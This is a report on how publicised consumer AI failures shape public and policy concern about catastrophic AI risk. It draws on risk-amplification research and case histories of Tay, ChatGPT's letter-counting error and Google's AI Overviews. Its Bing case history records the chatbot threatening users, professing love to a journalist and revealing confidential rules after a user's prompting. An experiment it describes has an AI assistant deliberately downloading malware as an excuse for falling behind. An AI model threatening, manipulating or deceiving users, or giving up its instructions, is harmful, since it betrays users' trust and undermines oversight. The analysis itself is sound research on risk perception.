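# How Consumer AI Blunders Shape Public and Policy Views of AI Risk

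## Consumer AI blunders and how news of a risk spreads

A consumer AI blunder is a publicised, embarrassing failure of an AI product that ordinary people use. It is easy to understand and does little direct harm. Such failures became regular news after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and other companies brought chatbots and AI search summaries to hundreds of millions of people. In the same years, researchers, company heads and governments argued about catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a lasting loss of human control, whether through misuse or its own actions.

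Most people see consumer AI blunders firsthand or in screenshots, but encounter catastrophic AI risk only as a prediction. Observers disagree about how the blunders affect opinion about catastrophic risk. Silly mistakes might take attention away from graver dangers or make AI look too weak to be dangerous. They might also create general distrust or suggest that developers do not control what they build, or they might have no effect. Few studies test these possibilities directly, so much of the argument relies on older research into how people judge hazards and how news of accidents spreads. That research developed around nuclear reactors, chemicals and waste dumps, so its terms need to be applied to chatbots with some care.

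### What counts as a blunder

Borderline cases, such as one comic error from 2024, help clarify each part of the definition. When users asked ChatGPT how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", it often answered two, and screenshots spread across the internet. The case fits the definition because nobody was harmed, a child could check the answer, the company looked foolish, and people shared the mistake. Had it stayed in a private conversation, it would have been an error but not a blunder. The cause is harder to understand than the mistake, since language models process text in chunks of several letters rather than letter by letter, but the definition requires only that the failure be obvious.

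Offensive output is less clear-cut. In March 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot named Tay on Twitter. Users goaded it into racist and antisemitic posts, and the company withdrew it within a day and apologised. Whether that was "little direct harm" depends on how much weight one gives to insult, and the users share some of the blame. Tay still counts because the damage was limited to words, which most people encountered as a story about Microsoft. It would not count if it had stirred up a mob against a named person.

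The term "blunder" here excludes failures that injure someone. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi struck her, stopped, then pulled towards the kerb and dragged her about twenty feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits the same month. The taxi was a consumer product and its failure was public and humiliating, but the injury was serious. Grouping this case with harmless errors, such as a chatbot miscounting the r's in "strawberry", would make it impossible to tell whether the public reacted to the embarrassment or to the injury.

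Whether an AI error is a blunder or a serious incident depends on what happens as a result, not on the kind of error. If a chatbot calls a poisonous mushroom edible, it has blundered if the reader laughs and posts the answer, but it has caused a serious incident if the reader eats the mushroom.

AI risks can be roughly grouped by size. Everyday risks are common and limited. In 2024, for example, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about 800 Canadian dollars to a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. Severe risks would kill many people or do great economic damage, but society could recover. An attacker using AI to shut down a region's hospitals for a week would be one example. A catastrophic risk would be a group using AI to design a pathogen, then releasing it and killing a large share of humanity. Someone who changes her mind about human extinction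 after reading about the strawberry blunder is reasoning from a small error that has already happened to a catastrophe that is still hypothetical.

### From event to ripple

The standard account of such jumps is the social amplification of risk framework (SARF). Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) set it out in *The Social Amplification of Risk* to explain why hazards that technical experts rate as minor sometimes produce strong public concern and large economic damage. Their main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The radiation released will probably kill no one, but the accident devastated the utility that owned the plant, brought stricter regulation and hardened opposition to nuclear power. An analysis that multiplies the probability of an accident by the deaths it causes leaves out nearly all of these effects.

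The account starts with a risk event, defined as any event that manifests the risk and sets off signals about it. This can be an accident of any size, the discovery of pollution, or a report that people have been near a toxin.

The term "signal" comes from communications theory, where "amplification" covers both strengthening and weakening a message between source and receiver. A message about a risk can hold several kinds of meaning. In the strawberry story, the factual content is that a chatbot miscounted. Readers may infer that it cannot do sums either, and they may judge that nobody should charge money for it. The story may also carry a symbol, such as "Silicon Valley hype", that affects readers more than the other three meanings combined. Kasperson and colleagues thought that adding or removing symbols might be the most powerful way to change a message's strength.

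Signals then pass through amplification stations, which are the people, groups and institutions that receive a signal, interpret it and send it on. The 1988 paper lists the scientist who assesses the risk, the agency that manages it, news media, activist organisations, opinion leaders, and networks of friends and colleagues. Each station can alter a signal twice, first when receiving it and again when recoding it for the next audience. The paper hypothesises that a station filters out most of what arrives, decodes the rest and draws inferences from it. The station then attaches values to the result, checks that interpretation against its peers' views, forms an intention to tolerate the risk or act against it, and acts.

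Filtering can begin before any journalist is involved. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed ethylene dibromide, a fumigant for soil and grain. The public was very worried about contaminated food and groundwater, and the agency focused on those two sources of exposure, although it knew that leaded petrol was also a significant one. Politicians, reporters and the public therefore heard from the start about the cancer risk from food and water, but not from air.

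The volume of information, its dramatisation and open dispute among experts all affect how strongly news of a risk comes through. Volume has an effect whether or not the reports are accurate, and the 1988 paper notes in passing that repeated stories pull attention towards one risk and away from others. Expert disputes raise doubt about whether anyone understands the hazard. During the Three Mile Island accident, for example, a dramatic report warned that a hydrogen bubble might blow the head off the reactor within two days, and fear rose near the plant and around the world. The paper questions whether reassurance can undo such effects, even when coverage is balanced, and cites the physicist Alvin Weinberg's remark that it is harder to "unscare" people than to scare them.

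In the second stage, people interpret the information and respond to it. They use mental shortcuts, take cues from the groups they belong to, and consider what the event might mean for the future. They may also attach a stigma to a place or a technology and then avoid it. These responses produce secondary effects such as lost sales, new rules, higher insurance costs, protest, and lasting distrust of institutions. Other people notice these effects and react to them, so the impact spreads from the immediate victims to the company or agency, then to the rest of the industry and sometimes beyond it.

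News of a risk in one producer's goods can also hurt its competitors. Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of its Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination. French producers of the same cheese were pleased at first, but then worldwide consumption from all makers fell by more than 25%. The response to a risk can also increase the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators shut down and restarted reactors more often for safety checks, and shutdown and restart are the riskiest phases of running a reactor.

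The ripples that matter most for AI are those that spread from one technology to another, but the evidence for them is thin. The 1988 paper says only that Three Mile Island "may even have" raised concern about chemical manufacturing and genetic engineering. More than thirty years later, in *The social amplification of risk framework*, Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022) still described such ripples as an important feature that few researchers had tried to verify. They cited one exception, in which Cox and colleagues reanalysed workshops where members of the British public discussed new methods of removing carbon dioxide from the air. Participants kept bringing up fracking, the contested technique for extracting shale gas, and complaining that "they told us it was safe". Distrust had clearly spread between technologies that had little in common except the sort of people vouching for them.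 Workshops like these can show how people reason, but not how many others share that reasoning or whether it lasts.

Research on genetically modified foods hints at how long the effects of such news last. Frewer, Miles and Marsh found that people saw more risk and less benefit in these foods when alarming but unpublished findings set off heavy coverage. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?*, which recounts the study, adds that perceived risk appeared to fall as coverage faded, but perceived benefit stayed low for at least a year. Measuring only perceived risk would have missed this longer effect.

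### When a serious hazard draws little response

The same process can also have the opposite effect, called attenuation, in which a hazard that experts rate as serious draws little public response. The examples in the 1988 paper are smoking, driving without a seat belt, indoor radon (a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground into houses) and aflatoxins, which are potent carcinogens that occur in peanut butter. A UK government summary of research on the framework also gives radon as an example of attenuation, and contrasts it with BSE, or mad cow disease, as a risk that may have been amplified.

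Some attenuation is necessary, since nobody could get through a day while attending to every danger, but it also harms people. Cantor and colleagues applied the framework to opioid addiction in the United States and found that the public response stayed muted until about 2011 while warning signals grew, which allowed the problem to become a national emergency. Schweizer and colleagues studied systemic risks, which spread through many connected systems at once, in the same journal issue as the Cantor study and the 2022 review by Kasperson and colleagues. They concluded that the public tends to play these risks down because they feel distant, their course is ambiguous, and people distrust the scientific assessments of them. Catastrophic AI risk fits that description fairly well. If the parallel holds, the public would under-respond to it even without chatbot blunders, so muted concern after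 a blunder would be poor evidence that the blunder reduced concern.

Hopfer and colleagues, whose work the 2022 review also covers, showed that social media can amplify a risk for some audiences while attenuating it for others. An average that stays flat after a blunder may therefore hide opposite shifts in different audiences.

### Dread, unfamiliarity and signal value

SARF describes how news of a risk spreads but contains little about which events will spread. For that, it draws on the work of the psychologist Paul Slovic, who helped develop it and had summarised a decade of research on how lay people judge risk in *Perception of risk* (1987). In one early study, Slovic and his collaborators asked experts, students and members of civic groups to rate thirty activities and technologies on nine qualities, such as whether people run the risk voluntarily and whether the harm is delayed. All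 the groups gave similar ratings, with nuclear power at or near the worst end of every scale.

Across many hazards, the qualities group into two broad factors. Slovic called one dread. A hazard scores high on it if people feel they cannot control it, if it could kill many at once, and if those who bear the danger are not those who benefit. The other factor is how unknown the hazard is. A hazard scores high on this if it is new, hard to observe, slow to show its effects, and poorly understood by science. Dread is the strongest predictor of how risky laypeople think something is and how strictly they want governments to regulate it. Experts' ratings of overall risk follow expected deaths more closely, which is a large part of why the two groups misunderstand each other.

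Unfamiliarity matters more for signal value, the idea Slovic contributed to the 1988 framework. An event's signal value is how much it seems to reveal about further and worse events to come, regardless of the damage it did. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little stir beyond the families, because everyone understands trains and learns nothing new about them from the wreck. A small accident in a nuclear reactor or a genetic engineering laboratory can cause an uproar, because people read it as a sign that nobody understands or controls the system. Kasperson and colleagues listed such events with the messages people take from them. When chemicals leak beyond the boundary of a waste site, the public takes the news as a sign that the managers are not in control. When scientists quarrel over a health study, people take it as a sign that the experts do not understand the hazard. Official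 statements that a contaminant poses less risk than other things in life can also backfire, since people may conclude that the managers do not care about those who will be harmed.

A consumer AI blunder rates high on unfamiliarity but low on dread, whereas a reactor accident rates high on both. The technology is new and its workings are obscure even to its makers, so by Slovic's reasoning a small mishap should tell people a lot about what might come next. But blunders are also funny, or at least undignified, so they inspire little dread. Familiarity should also weaken the signal. The hundredth absurd chatbot answer is closer to the familiar train wreck than to the reactor accident, so later blunders should move opinion less than early ones did, unless they reveal a new kind of failure.

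People also judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1973 as the availability heuristic. In one of their experiments, most people judged that letters such as K and R appear more often at the start of English words than in third place. The reverse is true, but it is much easier to think of words by their first letter. According to the 1988 paper, dramatic accidents make a hazard seem more likely in the same way, by making it easier to remember and imagine. News coverage can substitute for experience. The paper cites a study by Combs and Slovic in which people's estimates of the main causes of death correlated with the newspaper space each cause received. The coverage may not have caused those estimates, since newspapers also write about what their readers already fear.

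For everyday AI risk, the availability heuristic clearly predicts that someone who has seen twenty ridiculous answers will expect the next one to be wrong. Its prediction about catastrophe is much less clear, because the chatbot failures that come easily to mind are small and look nothing like an engineered pandemic. Remembering them could make disaster easier or harder to imagine, depending on what people take them to be examples of.

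### Objections to the framework

The most persistent complaint about SARF is that the word "amplification" seems to imply a correct level of response to compare against. Arie Rip and Steve Rayner both raised difficulties of this kind in 1988, in the same journal volume as the original paper, and a risk researcher restated them in a James Hutton Institute blog post, *It was like the Titanic*. The researcher points out that someone counting mentions of the Zika virus on Twitter can't tell how many are too many. The researcher also has a partner who is a statistician and a more nervous flyer, and asks which of the two has the risk wrong. The terms are political as well, because calling a worry amplified belittles the people who hold it, and calling a risk attenuated is a way of lobbying for more action on it.

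Kasperson and colleagues offered an answer in the paper that introduced the framework. The paper denies that there is any "true" risk for society to distort, and treats the public's response as part of what determines how large the risk is. But it also opens with risks that are minor "as assessed by technical experts", and its examples of attenuation make no sense without that standard. In a later review, Kasperson and colleagues point to a solution by Busby and Duckett, who drop the expert standard and ask how groups come to hold views of a risk that other groups contest. This approach is coherent, but it leaves "amplified" meaning little more than "greater than somebody else thinks right".

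Researchers can judge public concern about radon against expert estimates, because epidemiologists can count lung cancers. Catastrophic AI risk has no past cases to count, and well-informed people disagree about its probability. Researchers can measure whether concern rose or fell after a blunder, but they can't use SARF to show that the new level is too high or too low.

Rayner objected that the framework mixes two metaphors. An amplifier makes a signal louder, whereas ripples in a pond carry consequences outward. An amplified risk can therefore mean one that people talk about more or one that does more damage. The James Hutton Institute post observes that these meanings differ when a risk is attenuated. Before the fire at Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, the danger received little attention, which made it worse. The same confusion is easy to make with AI, since people can joke about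 a chatbot for a week and the jokes may have no consequences.

Critics also question SARF's predictive power, because it can explain any outcome once it is known. If the public panics, stations amplified the signal, and if the public is unconcerned, they attenuated it. SARF's developers largely concede the point. In 1988 they called it a "fledgling conceptual framework" and said time would show whether a predictive theory would follow. In 2022 they wrote that it had not become one, but defended it as a way to organise evidence and find hypotheses worth testing. The opioid study reached the same conclusion about its own use of the framework. *Social amplification of risk*, an analysis of media coverage and public response across 128 hazard events, provides some evidence against the criticism. It found that amplification appeared to vary systematically with the characteristics of the risk and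 the event. If so, forecasts should be possible in principle. But finding a pattern in past events is easier than predicting the next one, and these were physical hazards, where the size of the accident can at least be measured.

For this report's purposes, SARF is weakest in its treatment of the media. *After amplification* (2003) called the mass media's role as an amplification station a core question that the framework had left unresolved. Two reports for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, came to similar conclusions. HSE (2001) found that laypeople combine news with personal experience and use the media with some sophistication, rather than passively absorbing expert knowledge. It judged SARF good at raising questions but unable to explain fully how a varied media affects opinion. HSE's *The impact of social amplification of risk on risk communication*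 (2001) found that SARF did not capture the full complexity of risk issues in the UK.

Social media have widened the gap. A reader who reposts a screenshot with a joke attached is now a station with her own audience, and ranking algorithms decide how far the joke goes. In an experiment by Moussaïd and colleagues, described in the 2022 review, people passed information about a risk along chains of ten, and the messages became shorter and less accurate. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* cites Wardman and Löfstedt's argument that a message can spread further on social media without a matching rise in perceived risk. According to the 2022 review, researchers have put more effort into measuring coverage than into studying how it changes people's minds.

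## Four ways a blunder could change concern about catastrophe

SARF describes how a signal passes from one station to the next, but not what the person at the end of the chain concludes from it. A blunder could change that person's concern about catastrophe in four ways, all of which depend on premises that may be false. Two would make her less worried. In displacement, the blunder takes up attention or worry that would have gone to more serious dangers. In capability inference, it makes AI look too weak to be dangerous. The other two would make her more worried. In distrust spillover, one product's failure makes her suspicious of other AI systems and their makers. In control inference, she concludes that developers cannot control what they build, and so that worse could follow.

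### Displacement and the finite pool of worry

A blunder displaces concern about catastrophe only if people have a limited supply of attention or worry, the blunder uses some of it, and that portion would otherwise have gone to catastrophic risk. The third assumption is the weakest. Someone who spends ten minutes laughing at screenshots of a blunder might otherwise have spent that time on football, and if she never thinks about catastrophic risk, she has no concern about it to displace.

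The idea that people have a limited supply of concern comes from psychology. Linville and Fischer proposed in 1991 that people have limited emotional resources for coping with events, and therefore prefer to spread those events over time. Elke Weber, who studies how people make decisions about the climate, proposed a related "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, which holds that as people worry more about one threat, they worry less about others. In *Experience-based and description-based perceptions of long-term risk* (2006), she warned that campaigns to raise concern about global warming needed care because they might lower concern about other risks.

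Weber (2010), in *What Shapes Perceptions of Climate Change?*, describes a test she ran with two colleagues on farmers in Argentina. The farmers made the same planting decisions under two scenarios and rated from 0 to 10 how much they worried about politics, the weather, the cost of supplies and crop prices. The second scenario added a forecast of a bad La Niña season. The farmers worried more about the climate but less about politics, although the political risk was the same in both scenarios. Weber also cites American polls in which the share of people calling climate change a "very serious" problem was 47% until April 2008 and fell to 35% by October 2009, after the financial crisis. The farm study is better evidence, since much else happened in America in those eighteen months. But the farmers were weighing several risks in a single business decision, which is unlike reading the news.

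COVID-19 allowed a much larger test. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) analysed all the links that Facebook users in the United States shared between August 2019 and December 2020. Links about climate change made up a median of 0.25% of daily shares before late March 2020 and 0.05% over the following months, a fall of 80%. The absolute number of climate links also fell, so the decline was not just the result of people sharing more pandemic news. Sharing of climate links recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires.

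Worry about climate change fell much less than attention to it during the pandemic. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and again in June 2020, about three months into lockdown. Their ratings of how serious climate change was did not change significantly on three of four measures. On the fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% named climate change and 33% COVID-19. Meanwhile, the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" more than halved.

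Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found the same split between attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. The researchers concluded that attention may well be finite, but that there is limited evidence that worry is.

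Studies of emotions in tweets point the other way. Smirnov and Hsieh examined nearly 19 million tweets from 2019 to 2021. According to Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022), they found that as COVID-19 cases and deaths rose, people tweeted less about climate change, and with less fear and anger. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) reached a similar result with nearly 24 million posts, after controlling for news coverage, natural disasters and the 2020 election. The link was strongest in 2020 and weakened over the next two years. These studies measure the wording of posts by whoever was still tweeting about the climate, so they can't show that any particular person worried less. Spisak and colleagues point out that surveys have a different flaw, since respondents may say they are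 concerned because it seems the right answer.

It is also unclear why concern sometimes falls. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* distinguishes running out of worry from deliberately giving a chronic hazard lower priority while an acute one lasts. People who have deliberately lowered a hazard's priority can raise it again when the emergency ends.

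Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change may have become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. Catastrophic AI risk is a newer idea and may be easier to displace. But a pandemic that confined people to their homes competes for worry far more strongly than a silly answer from a chatbot. If the pandemic barely changed worry about the climate, a blunder probably displaces very little worry about catastrophe. It is more likely to draw attention away from catastrophic risk, making the risk less salient without changing how concerned people are.

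Displacement may also work in only one direction. *Interactions between concerns for the environment and other sources of concern* (Sotis, 2023) modelled public worries in 31 European countries from 2012 to 2019 with equations that ecologists use for predators and prey. Growing concern about the economy often reduced concern about the environment, but growing concern about the environment often raised concern about the economy. Sotis suggests a "pyramid of worries", with the environment at the top and the economy near the bottom, growing at the expense of the worries above it.

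If worries about AI form a similar pyramid, worry about everyday failures could displace worry about catastrophe, even if the reverse does not happen. Public debate has mostly been about the reverse, with critics saying that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as bias. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments tested that same direction and found no distraction, so they do not show whether blunders reduce worry about catastrophe.

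### The case that AI worries are complements

The opposing view is that worries about AI usually reinforce each other. Learning about one danger of a technology rarely makes its other dangers seem smaller. Worry about one issue may spread to others and raise the overall level, a tendency psychologists call affect generalization and Ekinci and Van Lange contrast with the finite pool of worry. The effect should be strongest between threats that seem related, as chatbot errors and AI catastrophe may, since they involve the same technology and the same few companies. Sisco and colleagues found that worries about COVID-19 and climate change rose together, and that this was only partly because people saw the two as connected.

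Many remedies, such as outside testing, incident reporting and the power to withdraw a faulty product, could also help with both small and large failures. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who once argued that talk of existential risk was a distraction, later said he had been wrong. He thought it had distracted neither the public nor the groups that lobby on AI. He said the groups working on present harms and on extreme risks had often benefited from each other's efforts, though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

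The argument holds better for worry than for resources, because legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited money. Someone who thinks wrong answers are the real problem with AI may also be satisfied once the answers improve, though better answers would do little about a system that its makers could not control. Debaters can attack the silliest item on a long list of dangers and ignore the rest, so a campaigner who opens with a comic blunder takes some risk.

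### Capability inference

A reader who sees an AI miscount the letters in "strawberry" may decide that AI can't cause a catastrophe. She is assuming that the error reveals the system's general ability, that later systems will stay weak, and that only a very capable AI could cause a catastrophe. The second assumption is the most doubtful, because warnings about catastrophe are mostly about AI that nobody has built yet. The first is also doubtful, since a program can be bad at spelling but good at chemistry. It is tempting because people expect AI to struggle with the same things they do, a habit researchers call human projection.

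Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a well-known argument of this kind in 2024. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that current models were far from rivalling the intelligence of pets. Asked whether AI might soon become powerful enough to be a hazard, he said this was "complete B.S.", according to Mind Matters' *AI is dumber than a cat?* A year earlier, he had called warnings of a threat to humanity "ridiculous", according to TechSpot. LeCun was judging the models as a whole, and his 2024 denial covered only the near future. Someone who draws the same conclusion from one screenshot has much less evidence and often drops the time limit.

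People partly carry over their beliefs about an AI's accuracy from one task to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated AI to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about images. Participants who ended one task with an accuracy estimate ten points higher began the next with an estimate three to four points higher. Within a task, they revised their beliefs at about half the rate prescribed by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence.

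By that measure, a blunder that lowered someone's estimate of a chatbot's spelling ability by 20 points would lower their estimate of its travel advice by six to eight points. But the participants moved between ordinary tasks with the same system in one sitting. A spelling mistake is much less closely related to what AI will be able to do in ten years, so the effect on those expectations may be weaker.

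### Distrust spillover

Distrust raises concern about catastrophe only if people lose trust in the failed product or its maker, extend that distrust to other AI systems, and then come to fear disaster. Experiments support the second step. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies of how people respond to failures of AI in government. In one, participants read that either an algorithm or a person in Arkansas had cut a disabled woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky. The average rating was 5.32 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

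Longoni and colleagues traced the difference to a belief that algorithms are all much alike. The difference disappeared when they told participants that the algorithms had little in common. Distrust should therefore spread less among people who know that chatbots differ than among people who think of "AI" as a single thing.

Moral judgements of one AI can also spread to others. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, described an office assistant that deliberately downloaded malicious software as an excuse for falling behind. Participants who read that a chatbot had done this rated chatbot assistants in general as more inclined to act immorally than participants who read about a harmless download (3.93 versus 2.74 on a seven-point scale). In a second experiment, which named the assistant Ezal, the effect extended to all AIs when Ezal was an AI, but not to all humans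 when Ezal was human. Deliberate sabotage is very different from miscounting letters, so the result bears more on a chatbot that seems malicious than on one that seems stupid.

The last link, from distrust to fear of disaster, is the weak one. In both sets of experiments, the people who judged AI more harshly gave no view on catastrophe. Someone who thinks all chatbots are unreliable may simply stop using them. Distrust of AI companies could also lower concern, because some of the most prominent warnings about catastrophe come from the executives who run them. People who think these executives exaggerate what their products can do may conclude that the executives exaggerate the danger too.

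### Control inference

Control inference is signal value applied to AI. A blunder raises concern about catastrophe in this way only if the reader thinks that the developers tried to prevent the behaviour and failed, that they would fail in the same way with a far more powerful system, and that they will build one anyway.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, argues for the general conclusion in *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*. It quotes Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who wrote for OpenAI in 2023 that the field had no way to steer or control a potentially superintelligent AI. They explained that current methods rely on human supervision, and that people will not be able to supervise an AI much smarter than themselves. A chatbot that misbehaves today adds to this argument because its developers failed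 to control it even though they could easily recognise the bad behaviour.

The first premise is the most fragile, however, because many blunders look like failures of ability. Nobody thinks ChatGPT miscounted the letters in "strawberry" because it was defying OpenAI. The racist posts by Microsoft's Tay fit the premise better, since the company clearly did not want them and learned of them when the public did. Even then, a reader may see an ordinary software bug that the company will soon fix.

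Prior beliefs about control probably affect which conclusion people draw from a blunder. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts on whether "we can always just turn off" AI systems that behave badly. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI whose work people cannot easily check, 15% agreed, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. Learning about the problem may have changed their minds, or people who already doubted that AI can always be turned off may have been more likely to read about it. In either case, someone who thinks we can always turn AI off has little reason to become more worried about catastrophe after a blunder.

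### If the two concerns are unrelated

The null hypothesis is that blunders have no effect on concern about catastrophe. People may see a wrong answer as a product quality problem and human extinction as a matter for science fiction or politics, and never connect the two. They could trust the next answer less and dislike the company without changing their view of catastrophe. This should be the starting assumption because it needs none of the premises above, and the most closely related experiments show that beliefs transfer slowly even between similar tasks.

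Even if polls showed no change in concern after a blunder, the blunder could still have affected people's views. The same person might expect AI to become less capable, which would lower their concern, and expect others to control it less well, which would raise it. To rule that out, a researcher would have to ask separately how capable people expect AI to become and how well they expect others to control it.

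### A simple model of perceived risk

A person's perceived risk is the product of those two beliefs, C × U. C is the probability she assigns to AI becoming capable enough to cause a catastrophe. U is the probability she assigns to AI going uncontrolled or being misused if it does become that capable.

Suppose she starts with C at 0.5 and U at 0.2, so her perceived risk is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. A silly error makes AI look weaker, so C falls to 0.4, and a little distrust raises U to 0.22. Her perceived risk drops to 0.4 × 0.22 = 0.088. A menacing error, such as a chatbot threatening a user, might leave C unchanged and raise U to 0.26, which would increase her perceived risk to 0.5 × 0.26 = 0.13. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from any study. Little of a belief carried over between tasks in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, so a one-fifth drop in C from a single silly error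 would be unusually large.

Writing C′ and U′ for the values after the blunder, perceived risk rises if

(C′/C) × (U′/U) > 1.

The product is 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88 for the silly error and 1 × 1.3 = 1.3 for the menacing one. After the silly error, U would have had to exceed 0.25 to outweigh the fall in C. Offsetting a fall in C takes a proportionally larger rise in U. For example, it takes a 25% rise in U to offset a 20% fall in C, and U must double to offset a 50% fall.

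The same blunder can therefore affect people differently depending on where they start. If a silly error lowers C by 20% for someone who already puts U at 0.9, it can only reassure her, because U would have to exceed 1 to offset the fall. For someone who trusts the off switch and puts U at 0.02, a rise to just 0.025 would offset the same fall. An engineer who judges AI's prospects from technical evidence may not change C at all after a comic failure, in which case any change in her concern must come from U.

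The formula does not include displacement, because a person can think about the risk less often while still believing it is 0.10. It also does not measure dread, and two people who both say 0.10 may feel very differently about it. Distrust spillover raises a person's U only if they come to think the makers are too careless or dishonest to handle a powerful system.

The table gives each mechanism's main prediction. Either displacement or capability inference could reduce concern, and only a question about capability would distinguish them. Distrust spillover and control inference are harder to separate, since both lower trust in developers. Researchers would need to ask whether people doubt the developers' honesty or their ability to control what they build.

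| Mechanism | Perceived capability of AI | Trust in developers | Concern about catastrophe | Salience of catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | No change | No change | Falls if worry is finite; no change if only attention is | Falls |
| Capability inference | Falls | Little change | Falls | Falls or no change |
| Distrust spillover | Little change | Falls, including for companies not involved | Rises, if distrust turns into fear | May rise |
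| Control inference | No change, or rises if the AI seems wilful | Falls, mainly in their ability to control AI | Rises | Rises |
| No relation (null hypothesis) | May fall for everyday tasks | May fall | No change | No change |

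## Two case histories: Bing's chatbot and Google's AI Overviews

In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot insulted and threatened users and declared its love to a journalist, which made it look wilful. In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews, the AI summaries at the top of its search results, looked stupid when they advised people to put glue on pizza. If the type of blunder matters, Bing should have prompted more control inference and AI Overviews more capability inference. Commentators roughly divided that way, but some people who thought AI was oversold also drew alarming conclusions from Bing.

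### How Bing's messages became news

Microsoft presented the new Bing, which ran on technology from OpenAI, on 7 February 2023. At first only testers from a waiting list could use it, so most people learned how it behaved from screenshots and news stories. One tester, a German student named Marvin von Hagen, got the chatbot to reveal its internal code name, Sydney, and what looked like its confidential rules, and he posted a screenshot on Twitter. When he asked it five days later what it knew about him, it called him "a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality", according to TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter*.

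In another exchange that spread on Twitter, the chatbot insisted that the new *Avatar* film was not out yet because the year was still 2022. On 14 February Pringle (2023), in *Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting 'unhinged' and argumentative, some users say*, brought such complaints to the readers of *Fortune*. The next day the programmer Simon Willison collected exchanges on his blog. Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press (AP) tried the chatbot himself. It complained about earlier coverage of its mistakes, threatened to expose him and compared him to Hitler, as O'Brien reported in *Is Bing too belligerent?*

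The best-known account is *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, by the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose (2023). Roose talked to the chatbot for two hours on the evening of 14 February. When he asked about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the mind that people repress, it replied that it wanted to be free, powerful and alive. Later it wrote that it loved him and that he was unhappy in his marriage. When he changed the subject to garden rakes, it gave him sensible advice before returning to the subject of love.

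All these people were amplification stations, and they changed the signal as they passed it on. Roose had asked the chatbot to be "as unfiltered as possible". Before it listed any wishes, it wrote that "this is not the real me" and that it was describing what a shadow self would feel if it had one. The *Times* headline above the transcript included "I Want to Be Alive" but neither qualification. Later writers relied more on secondhand accounts. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, had no access to the chatbot and relied on "tweets and articles". He recommended a list of examples by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whose roundup *AI #1* covered von Hagen, the *Avatar* exchange and the *Times* and AP stories.

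Microsoft kept the chatbot running, whereas in 2016 it had withdrawn Tay within a day. On 15 February, Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* that 71% of testers had given the AI's answers a thumbs up. It conceded that in sessions of 15 or more questions users could provoke replies outside "our designed tone". But O'Brien had met hostility after only a handful of questions. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan told him it was "disingenuous" to call the failures a matter of tone, since the chatbot sometimes defamed people and could suggest that users harm others.

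Microsoft soon limited users to five questions per session and 50 per day. *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* explained that very long sessions could confuse the model, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The company later raised the session limit to six and let users choose a more precise or more creative tone. In May, it expanded the service and described real-world testing as "critical to our success" (Microsoft, 2023). For Microsoft, at least, the consequences were limited to a few weeks of bad press and a cap on long chats.

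### What people concluded from Bing

Microsoft's executives treated the episode as ordinary product testing. On 15 February Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told Roose that the conversation was "part of the learning process". Yusuf Mehdi, a vice president, described the incidents as "literally a handful of examples" from about a million tester previews, according to WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* (2023). This account fits the null hypothesis because accepting it gives no reason to change one's view of catastrophic AI risk.

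But Scott also said that such behaviour would be "impossible to discover in the lab", and Mehdi made a similar point. They meant this as a defence of public testing, but it also supplies a premise of the control inference, that developers cannot tell in advance what their system will do. Learning from the public's experience is tolerable when the worst result is an insulted reporter, but it would be a poor method for a system whose first serious failure could kill people.

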